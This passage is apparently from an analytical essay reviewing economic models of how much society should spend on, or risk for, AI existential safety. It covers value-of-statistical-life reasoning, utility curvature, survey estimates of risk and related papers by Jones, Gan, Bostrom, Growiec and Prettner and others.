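The main evidence Jones cites on the size of the risk is a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024. It covered more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10%.

The survey questions were about permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and they either had no time limit or covered the next 100 years, so these answers don't estimate the chance of extinction within ten years. If the risk is spread evenly over a century, 5% is about 0.5% a decade and 10% is about 1.05%. The survey's medians are therefore consistent with Jones's baseline of 1% but below the 2.4% needed to justify spending. Someone who expects most of the danger in the next decade could get a much higher ten-year figure from the same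 answers.

In his slides for *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions whether the survey is reliable. He lists overconfidence and the framing of the questions among the possible sources of bias. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who complained that many questions took the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. These are reasons to trust the survey's estimates less, but they don't show what a better estimate would be.

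More recent figures vary enormously. *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier's (2025) comment on Jones's chapter, notes that some experts put the probability of extinction from AI as low as the annual odds of a deadly asteroid strike. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports a much higher figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose 2026 worked example puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if companies develop AI at full speed. This covers the roughly 18 months from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

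In Gan's model, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which people might survive. If one in 15 such catastrophes killed everyone, a 75% chance of losing control would mean a 5% chance of extinction, and the corrected equation would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year. But the 75% is a judgment, and it applies only if AI reaches the first of those milestones and developers do not slow down. The group also proposes limiting the existential risk each leading company may create, for example to 1% a month, which is as much as Jones's baseline assumes for a decade.

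Because the estimates are so far apart, how a decision-maker handles the uncertainty matters as much as any single figure. Lashkari suggests ambiguity aversion as one possibility, in which a decision-maker who can't settle on one probability chooses the policy that does best under the worst plausible one. If the plausible risks run from almost zero to 10%, that person would plan for 10% and, under Jones's other assumptions, spend 15.8% of GDP a year. Someone who averages the estimates would plan for a lower risk and spend less.

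### How much risk can money remove?

The assumptions about effectiveness have even less evidence behind them. Jones assumes that half the risk can be removed and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that, but he cites no study for either number. Lashkari puts two question marks next to the elasticity of 0.01 in the rough calculation. He also rewrites the calculation in dollars, which makes the gap between Jones's two answers easier to see. An elasticity of 0.01 implies spending about $1,000 per person, while the baseline implies almost $14,000.

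According to Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the probability of catastrophe. His own model treats safety knowledge as a stock that a leading AI company builds up by using computing power for research. He sets the productivity of that research to match the AI Futures Project's judgments. At that productivity, a company that put all its computing power into safety could halve the danger from a given AI model in 2.9 months.

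Gan's assumption makes safety research far cheaper than it is in Jones's baseline. Lashkari puts all AI investment in the United States at about 1% of GDP, so a few months of one company's computing power should cost only a small fraction of a year's GDP. Jones assumes that halving just the removable part of the risk costs a whole year's GDP. Both numbers are assumptions, and they differ enough to change how much to spend, even on a small risk.

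Suppose that spending 1% of one year's GDP, or about $300 billion, would halve the removable risk. With Jones's other baseline assumptions and all ten years of cost counted, the best level of spending on a 1% risk would be about 0.5% of GDP a year, or $150 billion. Over the ten years, this would remove nearly all the removable risk, and the benefits would be about eleven times the cost. Jones ends his slides with a similar figure, saying that spending $100 billion, or a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify. This modest claim holds only if money reduces the risk far more effectively than his baseline assumes.

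A better estimate would require a clearer idea of what the money would buy. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times column, notes that Jones does not say how to spend it. The column suggests paying computer scientists, lawyers and diplomats, and buying computing power. Chevalier adds that the technology for reducing AI risk is much less well defined than the technology for deflecting asteroids. A country could hire many more researchers and still not know how much they had reduced the risk.

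Lashkari also objects that most proposals for making AI safer would affect how people develop it. Jones's agent pays for safety out of income that grows regardless, so the model leaves out the loss from delaying AI's benefits. That loss is central to Gan's model. In one of his policies, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development along its original path. When safety research is just productive enough for this policy to stay within its limits on both danger and delay, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% if development continues at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. If safety research is less productive than that, meeting the same limit on danger could take years of delay.

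### Does expecting extinction weaken the case for preventing it?

In Jones's model, a larger risk always makes the agent willing to spend at least as much. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that the opposite can happen, because people who expect extinction have less reason to invest in the future. They ask how much weight people give to next year compared with this year. If M is the yearly chance of extinction and m is a person's yearly chance of dying from anything else, a selfish person multiplies the value of next year by

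(1 − M) × (1 − m).

Both risks reduce the value of the future in the same way. For a family whose births exactly replace its deaths, the factor is just 1 − M. Parents who care about their descendants can expect the family to continue after their own deaths, but extinction would end it. A higher perceived risk of extinction therefore makes both the selfish person and the family less patient. Growiec and Prettner conclude that both become less willing to pay for protection that only helps later.

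Jones's model avoids this effect by assuming that the danger comes only once. Suppose that everyone who survives the decade faces a 2% chance of extinction in each later year, whatever they spend now. The 30 years that the agent hoped to save would then be worth about a quarter less, so the agent would pay about a quarter less to survive the decade.

The size of the effect depends on whether people think they can reduce the later risk. Growiec and Prettner accept that their argument fails if people believe a measure would work, because the measure would then also make the future more worth investing in. They calculate how extinction risk affects patience, but not how much people would choose to spend on prevention. Their claim that greater danger weakens the incentive to prevent it is therefore convincing only for risks that people expect to continue whatever they do.

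For AI, it therefore matters whether safety work has lasting effects. If each new generation of systems brought a danger that earlier research could not reduce, surviving the first would be worth less. Gan assumes in his main scenario that knowledge gained now continues to protect people from later, more capable models. If so, early spending would also reduce the later risks.

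## How much extinction risk would the same valuation accept in exchange for growth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones studied how long a society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but could kill them all. Growth compensates people for the risk, so he calculated how much risk they would accept rather than what they would pay for safety, as in his later spending model. In that later model, people pay for safety out of an income that doesn't depend on AI, so they never have to choose between safety and growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, with a VSL of $10 million and a risk of 1% a year, the acceptable total chance of extinction ranges from 2% to one in three, depending on how fast the marginal utility of consumption falls as people get richer.

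### When to stop

Suppose AI raises consumption growth to 10% a year, five times the average US rate over the past 150 years, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones chose 10% to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and he describes his risk figures as "completely made up". To keep the model simple, he assumes that all the growth and all the danger occur at once, after which survivors consume the same amount every year.

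Another year of AI raises consumption by g = 10% in every later year, but it also brings a δ = 1% chance of losing all those years. If v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, the expected loss is δ × v for each later year. Society should keep going while g is larger than δ × v, and stop when

v = g/δ = 10.

The same rule comes from maximising expected utility. If today's consumption is 1, T years of AI raise it to c = e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). The best T maximises e^(−δT) × u(c), and setting the derivative to zero gives

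u(c)/(u′(c) × c) = g/δ.

The left-hand side is v, the dollar value of a year of life (u/u′) divided by annual consumption.

Today's v comes from the VSL. If a 40-year-old has a VSL of $10 million and 40 years left, each year is worth $250,000, about six times the $40,000 that Jones uses for annual consumption. His later paper uses $56,000 for consumption, which would lower v to 4.5, but replacing the $10 million with the Department of Transportation's current VSL of $14.2 million raises it to 6.3.

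At v = 6, the extinction risk from the first year of AI is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, while AI raises consumption by 10%, so society should start. As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, rises. Society should stop once v reaches 10, because the loss then equals the gain.

Whether society should switch the AI on at all depends only on the VSL, the growth rate and the yearly extinction risk. With v at 6 and growth at 10%, the risk has to be below 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. If it is 2%, society should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature of utility.

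The acceptable extinction risk doesn't depend on population size, because the number of people multiplies both the gain from growth and the loss from extinction, and so cancels. Ord's objection about smaller countries therefore doesn't apply here, as long as they have the same v as the United States. The discount rate also cancels, because the gain and the loss both cover all later years.

### How the answer depends on curvature

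The VSL gives the value of a year of life at today's consumption, but the stopping rule also depends on how fast that value rises as consumption grows. Jones uses a standard family of utility functions in which the curvature γ determines that rate. He sets the utility of being dead to zero and adjusts each function so that v is 6 today.

| Curvature | Value of a year of life (today's consumption = 1) | Consumption when v = 10 | Years of AI | Total chance of extinction |
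|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log utility) | 6 + log c | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, log c has to rise by 4 before v reaches 10, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10% a year. American GDP per person has grown only about 18-fold since 1870. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or about two in three.

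With a curvature of 2, v = 7c − 1, so it rises linearly with consumption, c. It reaches 10 when c = 11/7, which takes only a 57% rise in consumption. People are soon rich enough that further growth isn't worth the risk of extinction.

Safer AI can lead society to accept more total risk. If the yearly risk were 0.5% instead of 1%, society would not stop until v reached 20. With log utility, that would take 140 years and bring the total chance of extinction to 50%. With a curvature of 2, it would take 11 years, and the total would be 5.3%, compared with 4.4% at the 1% yearly risk.

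People with different incomes would also disagree about when to stop. With a curvature of 2, everyone wants to stop at the same level of consumption, about $63,000 a year on Jones's figures. If AI raised everyone's consumption at the same rate, an American who consumed more than that would not want to use it, and one who consumed $20,000 would want to use it for about 11 years. Jones concludes that the poor would be more willing to accept the risk. Using a single average VSL hides this disagreement, and so does assuming that everyone shares in the growth.

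### A single gamble

In a second model, Jones puts all the danger at the moment society adopts the AI, when everyone dies with probability δ. If people survive, consumption grows permanently at 10% a year, compared with 2% without AI. People have a 1% chance of dying of other causes each year, and the model discounts the future by another 1% a year.

With a curvature of 2, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c. If consumption were infinite, each year would be worth 7, and dividing by the combined rate of 2% gives a total of 350. Because consumption is finite, the 1/c term takes something off this total, and it takes off less when growth is faster:

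Without AI: 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325.

With AI: 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7.

Adopting the AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × 341.7 is more than 325, where δ is the extinction risk, so the largest acceptable risk is 4.9%. The table gives this cut-off for other cases, including a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
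|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption adds little when the curvature is 2 because utility then has an upper limit. A year is worth 6 at today's consumption and cannot be worth more than 7, so unlimited wealth would raise its value by only a sixth. With a curvature of 3, it would raise it by only a twelfth. Ordinary growth would provide some of that improvement anyway, which further lowers the cut-off for acceptable risk.

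Utility has no upper limit when its curvature is 1 (log utility) or less, so infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and notes that much of economics uses a curvature above 1. But to say that utility has a limit is to make a claim about how good life could become, and an unappealing conclusion doesn't show whether that claim is true.

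Jones's formula can include people not yet born, but the numbers in the table also apply to a sum over present people alone, because the equations are the same when there are no births and the personal discount rate is 1%. The cut-offs are therefore a fair guide to how much risk is acceptable when we add up only present lives.

### Why longer lives justify larger risks

An AI that could make consumption grow at 10% a year might also cure diseases. If it cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy in the model would rise from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable extinction risk would then rise from 4.9% to 29% with a curvature of 2, and from 1.9% to 27% with a curvature of 3.

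Extra years of life aren't subject to the upper limit on utility, because each one adds a full year's worth of utility. With discounting, halving the death rate makes the future equivalent to 67 years instead of 50. A person would accept up to a 25% chance of death for that alone, since a 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain. Even if AI cut the death rate by only a tenth, the cut-off with a curvature of 2 would double to about 9.7%.

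The 100-year life expectancy Jones uses is longer than the average person now has left. If people had 40 years left, as in his calculation of v, and AI doubled that to 80, the cut-off for acceptable extinction risk would be about 40% with a curvature of 2. Present people have relatively few years to lose, so they place a high value on medical progress that arrives soon.

Jones also tries a much lower discount rate. Without medical progress, caring more about the future makes people more cautious, and the cut-off for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with a curvature of 2. With the death rate halved, the lower discount rate instead raises the cut-off from 30% to 91%. Unlike the earlier cut-offs, this result depends on future births, because the longer lives of future generations count for almost as much as those of people alive now.

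The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes longer lives his main argument. He considers only existing people and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since 170,000 people die every day without it. On average, people alive now have about 40 years left. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately, if the alternative is never to launch it, then increases life expectancy whenever the risk x of killing everyone satisfies

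(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below 97%. If superintelligence extended life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life 1,000 years from now as much as next year. If future years lose 3% of their value annually, the limit in Bostrom's equations is about 44%, assuming that life gets longer but no better. He also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. To allow for this, he uses a utility function from health economics in which extra years are worth gradually less, but a risk of up to 40% would still be justified for a doubled life. That function is based on people's answers about ordinary lifespans, which provide little evidence about the value of living for 1,400 years.

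The option of waiting changes the result even more. Suppose safety research lowers the risk from a launch by 10% a year, and each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch. Under Bostrom's formula without discounting, an immediate launch is then best only if the risk is below about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years, which brings it down to 19%. A 97% risk is therefore acceptable only if people cannot make the launch safer first.

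Jones acknowledges that his models leave out this option. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, extended the models to include it. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, he found cases in which a pause is best. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the risk of deploying AGI against the other risks humanity faces while it waits. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he thought selfish actors should accept even more risk.

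Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once people have a system they can study, so he tends to favour reaching that point quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, and in an online version of the paper he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He also leaves out future generations, whose interests could favour a much longer wait.

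### Why Growiec and Prettner accept so little risk

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) asks how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for rapid growth. Growiec and Prettner compare 1.75% growth with humans in charge to 30% growth after AI takes over the main decisions, and discount the future at 3% a year. They assume that if the AI's goals conflict with human survival, everyone dies immediately. With log utility, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%. With their preferred utility curvature of 1.5, the limit is 0.28%, and with a curvature of 2 it is about 0.001%.

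These limits are far below Jones's mainly because Growiec and Prettner don't use the VSL to set the value of life. They assume that utility is zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level. With a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. If annual consumption is $40,000, this corresponds to a VSL of almost $700 million.

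The next table keeps their growth and discount rates but sets the value of a year of life at six years of consumption.

| Curvature | Limit found by Growiec and Prettner | Limit if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

People's own choices about risk would therefore not support the 0.28% figure. A planner might have good reasons to value survival much more than individuals value their own safety, but those reasons could not be based on the VSL.

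Growiec and Prettner also consider extinction that comes later. With a curvature of 1.5, the planner would accept an AI that was certain to end humanity, as long as extinction was at least 196 years away. With log utility, 42 years would be enough. The 196-year delay is equivalent to the 0.28% risk, because at a 3% discount rate the years after that date carry only 0.28% of the total weight. If the danger instead keeps growing with consumption, even only in proportion to its logarithm, the planner with a curvature of 1.5 never adopts the AI.

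Their planner would also sacrifice a lot for safety. With log utility, it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Consumption that grows at 30% a year would return to its original level in about seven years, so the sacrifice is smaller than it sounds. The figure applies to people in a fast-growing AI economy and is a poor guide to what today's economy should spend.

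### What today's choices can show about a much richer world

The one-in-three risk depends on log utility holding from $40,000 a year to $2.2 million, 55 times as much. Wage studies show how much a little extra money is worth to people at today's incomes, but they provide almost no evidence about incomes that high. Growiec and Prettner raise a related doubt about their own method. Economists often estimate the curvature of utility from how people spread consumption over time, and Growiec and Prettner call its use for extinction risk "uncharted territory".

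The best reply is that the cautious results don't depend on such a long extrapolation. In Jones's first model, society stops when consumption is 1.57 times today's level if the curvature is 2, and 1.27 times if it is 3. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would raise consumption by 57% in about 23 years, so economists can observe how people value their lives over that range. Larger differences also exist today, with average living standards about 50 times higher in the United States than in the poorest countries.

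But this reply assumes that the curvature is at least 2, and evidence about the VSL casts doubt on that. A 57% rise in consumption should raise the VSL from about $10 million to $25 million with a curvature of 2, but to only about $16 million with log utility. The Department of Health and Human Services assumes even slower growth, in proportion to earnings. If consumption kept pace with earnings and that assumption held forever, a year of life would always be worth six years of consumption and never reach 10. Society would therefore never switch off the AI, even though using it forever would make extinction certain.

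Few people would endorse that policy, which shows that the official assumption can't hold at every level of income. The assumption may still be accurate over the next few decades, and if it is, the cautious results lose much of their support. Official values can't be used to test it, because the department already assumes it when calculating them.

A curvature of 2 also gives implausible results at low incomes. If the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c, it falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. This implies that anyone who consumes less, including most people in the poorest countries, would be better off dead. Log utility avoids this, since life remains worth living even at a fiftieth of American consumption. But Growiec and Prettner point out that most of the estimates they cite from people's other economic choices put the curvature above log utility's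 value of 1. No single curvature seems to fit everything from extreme poverty to extreme wealth.

The reply also works less well for the one-time gamble, where consumption grows without end if humanity survives. The claim that infinite wealth could improve a year of life by only a sixth depends on the curvature staying at 2 forever. Someone who expects AI to create goods that no amount of money can buy today could reasonably reject that ceiling, and would then accept a larger risk.

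The VSL is most informative about whether a small amount of growth is worth a small risk. If a year of life is worth six times annual consumption, a permanent 1% rise in consumption is worth about a one-in-600 risk of death, whatever the curvature of the utility function. The VSL is much less informative about how much more risk a society should accept for further growth.

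## Can a price taken from small risks be used for one that kills everyone?

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from risks of around 1 in 10,000. A 1% risk of extinction is a hundred times larger, and people can't keep paying in proportion to the risk as it grows. Extinction would also kill everyone at once, which raises a separate doubt about whether a sum of individual payments can measure the loss.

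### Payments fall behind as the risk grows

Suppose a person has to pay for safety out of one year's consumption. As in Jones's spending model, utility has a curvature of 2 and the rest of their life is worth 180 years of consumption. Set the year's normal consumption at 1. Giving up a share m of it costs 1/(1 − m) − 1 in utility, and removing a risk of death p brings an expected gain of 180p. The most the person will pay is the m that makes these equal:

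1/(1 − m) − 1 = 180p, and so m = 180p/(1 + 180p).

When p is tiny, m is close to 180p, the proportional rule behind VSL sums. For larger risks, m is less than 180p because each further dollar the person gives up leaves them with less to live on and hurts more than the last.

Someone who is asked to bear a new risk has the opposite problem. Their willingness to accept (WTA) is the extra consumption k that makes up for the danger:

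1 − 1/(1 + k) = 180p, and so k = 180p/(1 − 180p).

The table gives all the amounts as a share of one year's consumption.

| Risk of death | Proportional rule | Most a person would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 15% | 22% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 47% | 900% |
| 1% | 180% | 64% | No sum is enough |

The three amounts agree at the risks that wage studies cover, but they differ at a risk of 1%. With consumption of $56,000 a year, each American would pay about $36,000 to remove that risk instead of $100,000, and the national total would drop from $33 trillion to about $12 trillion.

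With a curvature of 2, no amount of extra consumption can compensate for a risk above about 0.56%, because extra consumption cannot add more than 1 to the year's utility. This result depends on utility having an upper limit. With log utility, which has none, about five years' worth of extra consumption would make up for a 1% risk. The payment to remove that risk is less sensitive to curvature, at 83% of the year's consumption with log utility and 53% with a curvature of 3. The gap between what people would pay to remove a risk and what they would accept to bear it also affects the Kaldor–Hicks test, whose result can depend on whether people must pay for safety or be paid to accept the risk.

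These calculations depend on how much risk the payment removes, which can be much less than the total risk. Shulman and Thornley's programme lowers each American's risk of death by only 0.055 percentage points. At their cautious VSL, that reduction is worth 6.9% of a year's consumption by the proportional rule and 6.4% by the exact formula, so using the exact formula hardly changes their benefit estimate. Jones's spending model accounts for the difference between the two methods, but the simple multiplication that gives $33 trillion leaves it out.

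### Spreading the payment over many years

Few people would pay for a large gain in safety out of a single year's consumption if they could borrow or draw on savings. Spreading the cost over many years brings the total most of the way from 64% of a year's consumption back to the proportional figure of 180%. Ignoring interest, a person who pays equal amounts over ten years would give up about 15% of consumption each year to remove a 1% risk, or 153% of one year's consumption in total. Over 30 years, they would give up about 5.7% a year, or 170% in total.

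Compensation also becomes possible again. An extra 22% of consumption a year for ten years would make up for a 1% risk at the end of the decade. No ten-year payment could make up for a risk above 5.6%.

A society has fewer ways to spread the cost than one person does. If every country wanted to borrow at once, there would be nobody to lend, and the engineers and computers needed for safety work have to come out of current production. But a society can cut investment as well as consumption, which passes part of the cost on to later years, and a ten-year programme spreads its cost over the decade. With payments spread over ten years, the proportional rule would therefore overstate willingness to pay (WTP) by around a sixth for a 1% risk of extinction from AI within that decade. For a 10% risk, WTP would be 64% of consumption a year for ten years, compared with an impossible 180% under the proportional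 rule.

There is a limit to what a person would pay, even if they could spread the payments over the rest of their life. If they have 40 years left, each year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption and has a utility of 5.5 − 1/c. This reaches zero when consumption falls by 82%, so nobody would give up more than that, even to escape certain death. Giving up 82% of consumption for 40 years amounts to about $1.8 million, compared with a VSL of $10 million. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, suggest that people might pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death, but in a footnote they cite Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2018), who found a VSL of $8.4 million and a value of life "at gunpoint" of only $447,000.

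A country faces the same limit. Martin and Pindyck calculate that a typical VSL values the lives of all Americans at about $3,000 trillion, almost four times the present value of US GDP over the next 40 years. Under the proportional rule, the country would therefore spend more than all of that GDP to remove any risk above about 27%. To remove a 1% risk, it would spend about 4% of that GDP, which it could afford.

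In *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, Ayres and Sandilya (1986) showed that maximising expected utility limits how much people can sacrifice to make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. The limit falls in proportion to the catastrophe's probability, and they pointed out that the limit lowers the benefit-cost ratio of protection.

### What Covid-19 deaths were worth avoiding

Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, used the same reasoning early in the pandemic. They asked what share of one year's consumption Americans should be willing to give up to avoid the expected deaths. The proportional answer multiplies the death rate by the value of a year of life, in years of consumption, and by the number of years each victim would lose. With a death rate of 0.44%, which they based on antibody tests in Indiana, this gives

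0.44% × 6 × 14.5 ≈ 38%.

With a curvature of 2, the exact answer is 28%. At the 0.81% death rate implied by an Imperial College London study, the proportional answer is 70% and the exact one is 41%. Jones later cited the 28% as a share of GDP, but it is a share of consumption, which is smaller than GDP. On the 2023 figures in his later paper, 28% of consumption would be about 18% of GDP.

The victims of Covid-19 were mostly old, whereas extinction would kill people of every age. If the average victim lost 40 years instead of 14.5, avoiding a 0.44% death rate would be worth 51% of a year's consumption by the same formula. The age of the victims also explains much of the disagreement between early estimates. At the higher death rate, Hall and colleagues valued the lives at risk at $6.1 trillion. The economist Luigi Zingales had estimated $65 trillion, assuming many more deaths, 50 lost years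 per victim, and no curvature. Fifty years is far too high for Covid-19 but much closer to what the average person would lose to extinction.

Hall and colleagues assumed that the whole sacrifice comes out of one year's consumption and that investment stays unchanged. They expected that spreading the loss over time would give a figure between the exact and proportional ones, as it does in the example above.

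### Money matters less to people who may die anyway

So far, the people who pay have faced no danger except the one they remove. A high starting risk raises WTP, because people give up money more readily when they may not live to spend it. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call this the "dead-anyway" effect and illustrate it with Russian roulette. A rational player should pay more to remove one of four bullets than to remove the only bullet, though most people feel the opposite. With three bullets left, the player still has an even chance of dying, so their money is worth less to them.

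The full formula for the VSL includes the starting risk p:

VSL = (u − v)/((1 − p)u′ + pv′).

Here u is a person's utility from their wealth if they live, and v is the utility of the same wealth if they die, for example because it goes to their children. Again, u′ and v′ are the utility that one more dollar adds in each case. If a dollar has no value after death, v′ is zero and the VSL is multiplied by 1/(1 − p). Extinction fits this case well because it leaves no heirs. A starting risk of 1% then raises the VSL by about 1%, and a risk of 10% raises it by about 11%. The VSL doubles only when the starting risk reaches 50%.

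Pratt and Zeckhauser compared the dead-anyway effect with the falling payments described earlier, which they call the high-payment effect. In their example, an expected loss of one life falls either on one person or equally on 100 people. With their utility functions, a person who is sure to die would give about 48 of their 50 units of wealth for a one-in-four chance of survival. A hundred people who each cut their risk from 1% to 0.75% would give about 65 units in total for the same expected gain. The high-payment effect is stronger here, because one person cannot pay 65 units. If the chance of survival were only one in ten, the single person would give about 42 units and the hundred people about 26, so the dead-anyway effect would be stronger.

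They argued that governments should correct for the dead-anyway effect. A dying patient may spend almost everything on a small chance of a cure, but a government pays for treatment with the money of healthy taxpayers, who value it fully. People who did not yet know whether they would be the patient would choose to spend public money wherever it saved the most lives, at least if everyone were equally wealthy. With extinction, the patient and the taxpayer face the same risk, so everyone's money loses value equally and there is nothing to correct.

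In *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed*, Breyer and Felder (2002) object that the original explanation assumes there are no annuities or life insurance. An annuity lets people give up money they would leave at death in exchange for more income while they live. But the extra income comes from members of the pool who die early. With an extinction risk, either everyone dies or nobody does, so there are never survivors who can share the money of the dead, and this kind of contract can't insure people against extinction.

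### Pricing lost lives together with lost consumption

A VSL sum counts only deaths, but a catastrophe would also make many survivors poorer. Martin and Pindyck compare the two losses by calculating what fall in consumption would be as bad as dying. They set the VSL at seven times lifetime consumption. With a utility curvature of 2, a death then lowers utility as much as permanently losing seven-eighths of one's consumption. A disaster that kills 5% of people, roughly the toll of the 1918 influenza in Europe and the United States, is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption. One that kills 10% is as bad as a 41% fall.

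Their method can fill a gap in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, which counts deaths in a catastrophe that could spare up to four people in nine. Suppose such a catastrophe halved the survivors' consumption for good. In Martin and Pindyck's units, each death costs 7 and each survivor's poverty costs 1, so the total loss per person is

5/9 × 7 + 4/9 × 1 ≈ 4.3.

The survivors' losses add about 11% to the cost of the deaths, and would add 34% if their consumption fell by three-quarters. The estimate for a global catastrophe is therefore too low, but the estimate for extinction is unaffected.

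Martin and Pindyck also found that the amounts people would pay to remove separate threats do not add up. They considered one threat from pandemics and another from economic collapses, with a curvature of 3. Even in their low-risk case, people would permanently give up around 10% of consumption to end the threat of pandemics and 23% to end the threat of economic collapses. They would pay less than the sum of these to end both, because the first payment would leave them with less to spend on the second. But each threat also makes removing the other more valuable. People would make about 40% of the pandemic payment only because they also expect economic collapses, which would leave them poorer and make further losses hurt more. A price for AI risk that ignores every other danger could therefore be too low, and adding it to the prices of other dangers could give a total that is too high.

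They defend using the VSL by arguing that even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. In their low-risk case, that chance averages about 0.08% a year. A 1% risk of extinction over a decade is about 0.1% a year. The AI risk that Jones assumes is therefore no harder to price than a pandemic if only the size of the risk matters.

### Does it matter that everyone dies together?

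Extinction, unlike a pandemic, kills everyone. Chevalier, who tests Jones's approach against spending on asteroid defence, points out that Jones has to assume the cost of losing all human life equals the sum of the costs of losing each life. The assumption has precedents, but she doubts that it matches what societies would pay.

Two lotteries for a group of 100 people illustrate the assumption. In the first, exactly one person, chosen at random, will die. In the second, there is a 1% chance that all 100 will die and a 99% chance that nobody will. Each person's chance of dying is 1% in both lotteries, so by the proportional rule each would pay $100,000 to cancel either one, for a total of $10 million. The exact formula for payment from one year's consumption gives a total of $3.6 million, again the same for both lotteries.

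A sum of expected utilities is just as indifferent. If surviving gives each person a utility of U and dying gives zero, both lotteries have a total of

100 × 0.99 × U = 99U.

Both sums use only each person's own chance of death, so one certain death can count the same as a small chance of losing the whole group. Martin and Pindyck also treat the two alike, because they assume social welfare is proportional to the number of people alive. They list this assumption as an important caveat.

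### Arguments for treating the two lotteries differently

Many people feel that a disaster is worse than the same number of scattered deaths. But a concern for fairness can point the other way, as Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk*. Suppose there are two people, and a planner thinks it fairer to give each an independent 50% risk of death than to let one of them die for certain. Write D(n) for how good the planner considers an outcome with n deaths. The independent risks give a 25% chance of no deaths, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two, so the planner's preference means that

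¼D(0) + ½D(1) + ¼D(2) > D(1),

which simplifies to

½D(0) + ½D(2) > D(1).

The planner must therefore prefer a coin flip between no deaths and two deaths to one certain death. Keeney showed that anyone who favours equal risks and judges outcomes by the number of deaths must be willing to gamble on that number. Such a planner would choose the 1% chance that all 100 people die over one certain death. A planner averse to catastrophes would make the opposite choice.

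The proof depends on judging outcomes only by how many people die. In the lottery with one certain death, everyone has an equal 1% risk, so the risks themselves are not unfair. A planner could care about how evenly risk is shared and still be indifferent between the two lotteries, but they could not express this with a function of the number of deaths alone.

Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) gave people a similar choice in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, between the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of N and an independent 1-in-N risk of death for each person, which also means one death on average. Most respondents were averse to catastrophe and did not show the preference for equal risks that Keeney had described. With 100 people, the independent risks would leave about a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that more than one person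 does, so the survey tested attitudes to a few extra deaths and provides little evidence about attitudes to the death of everyone.

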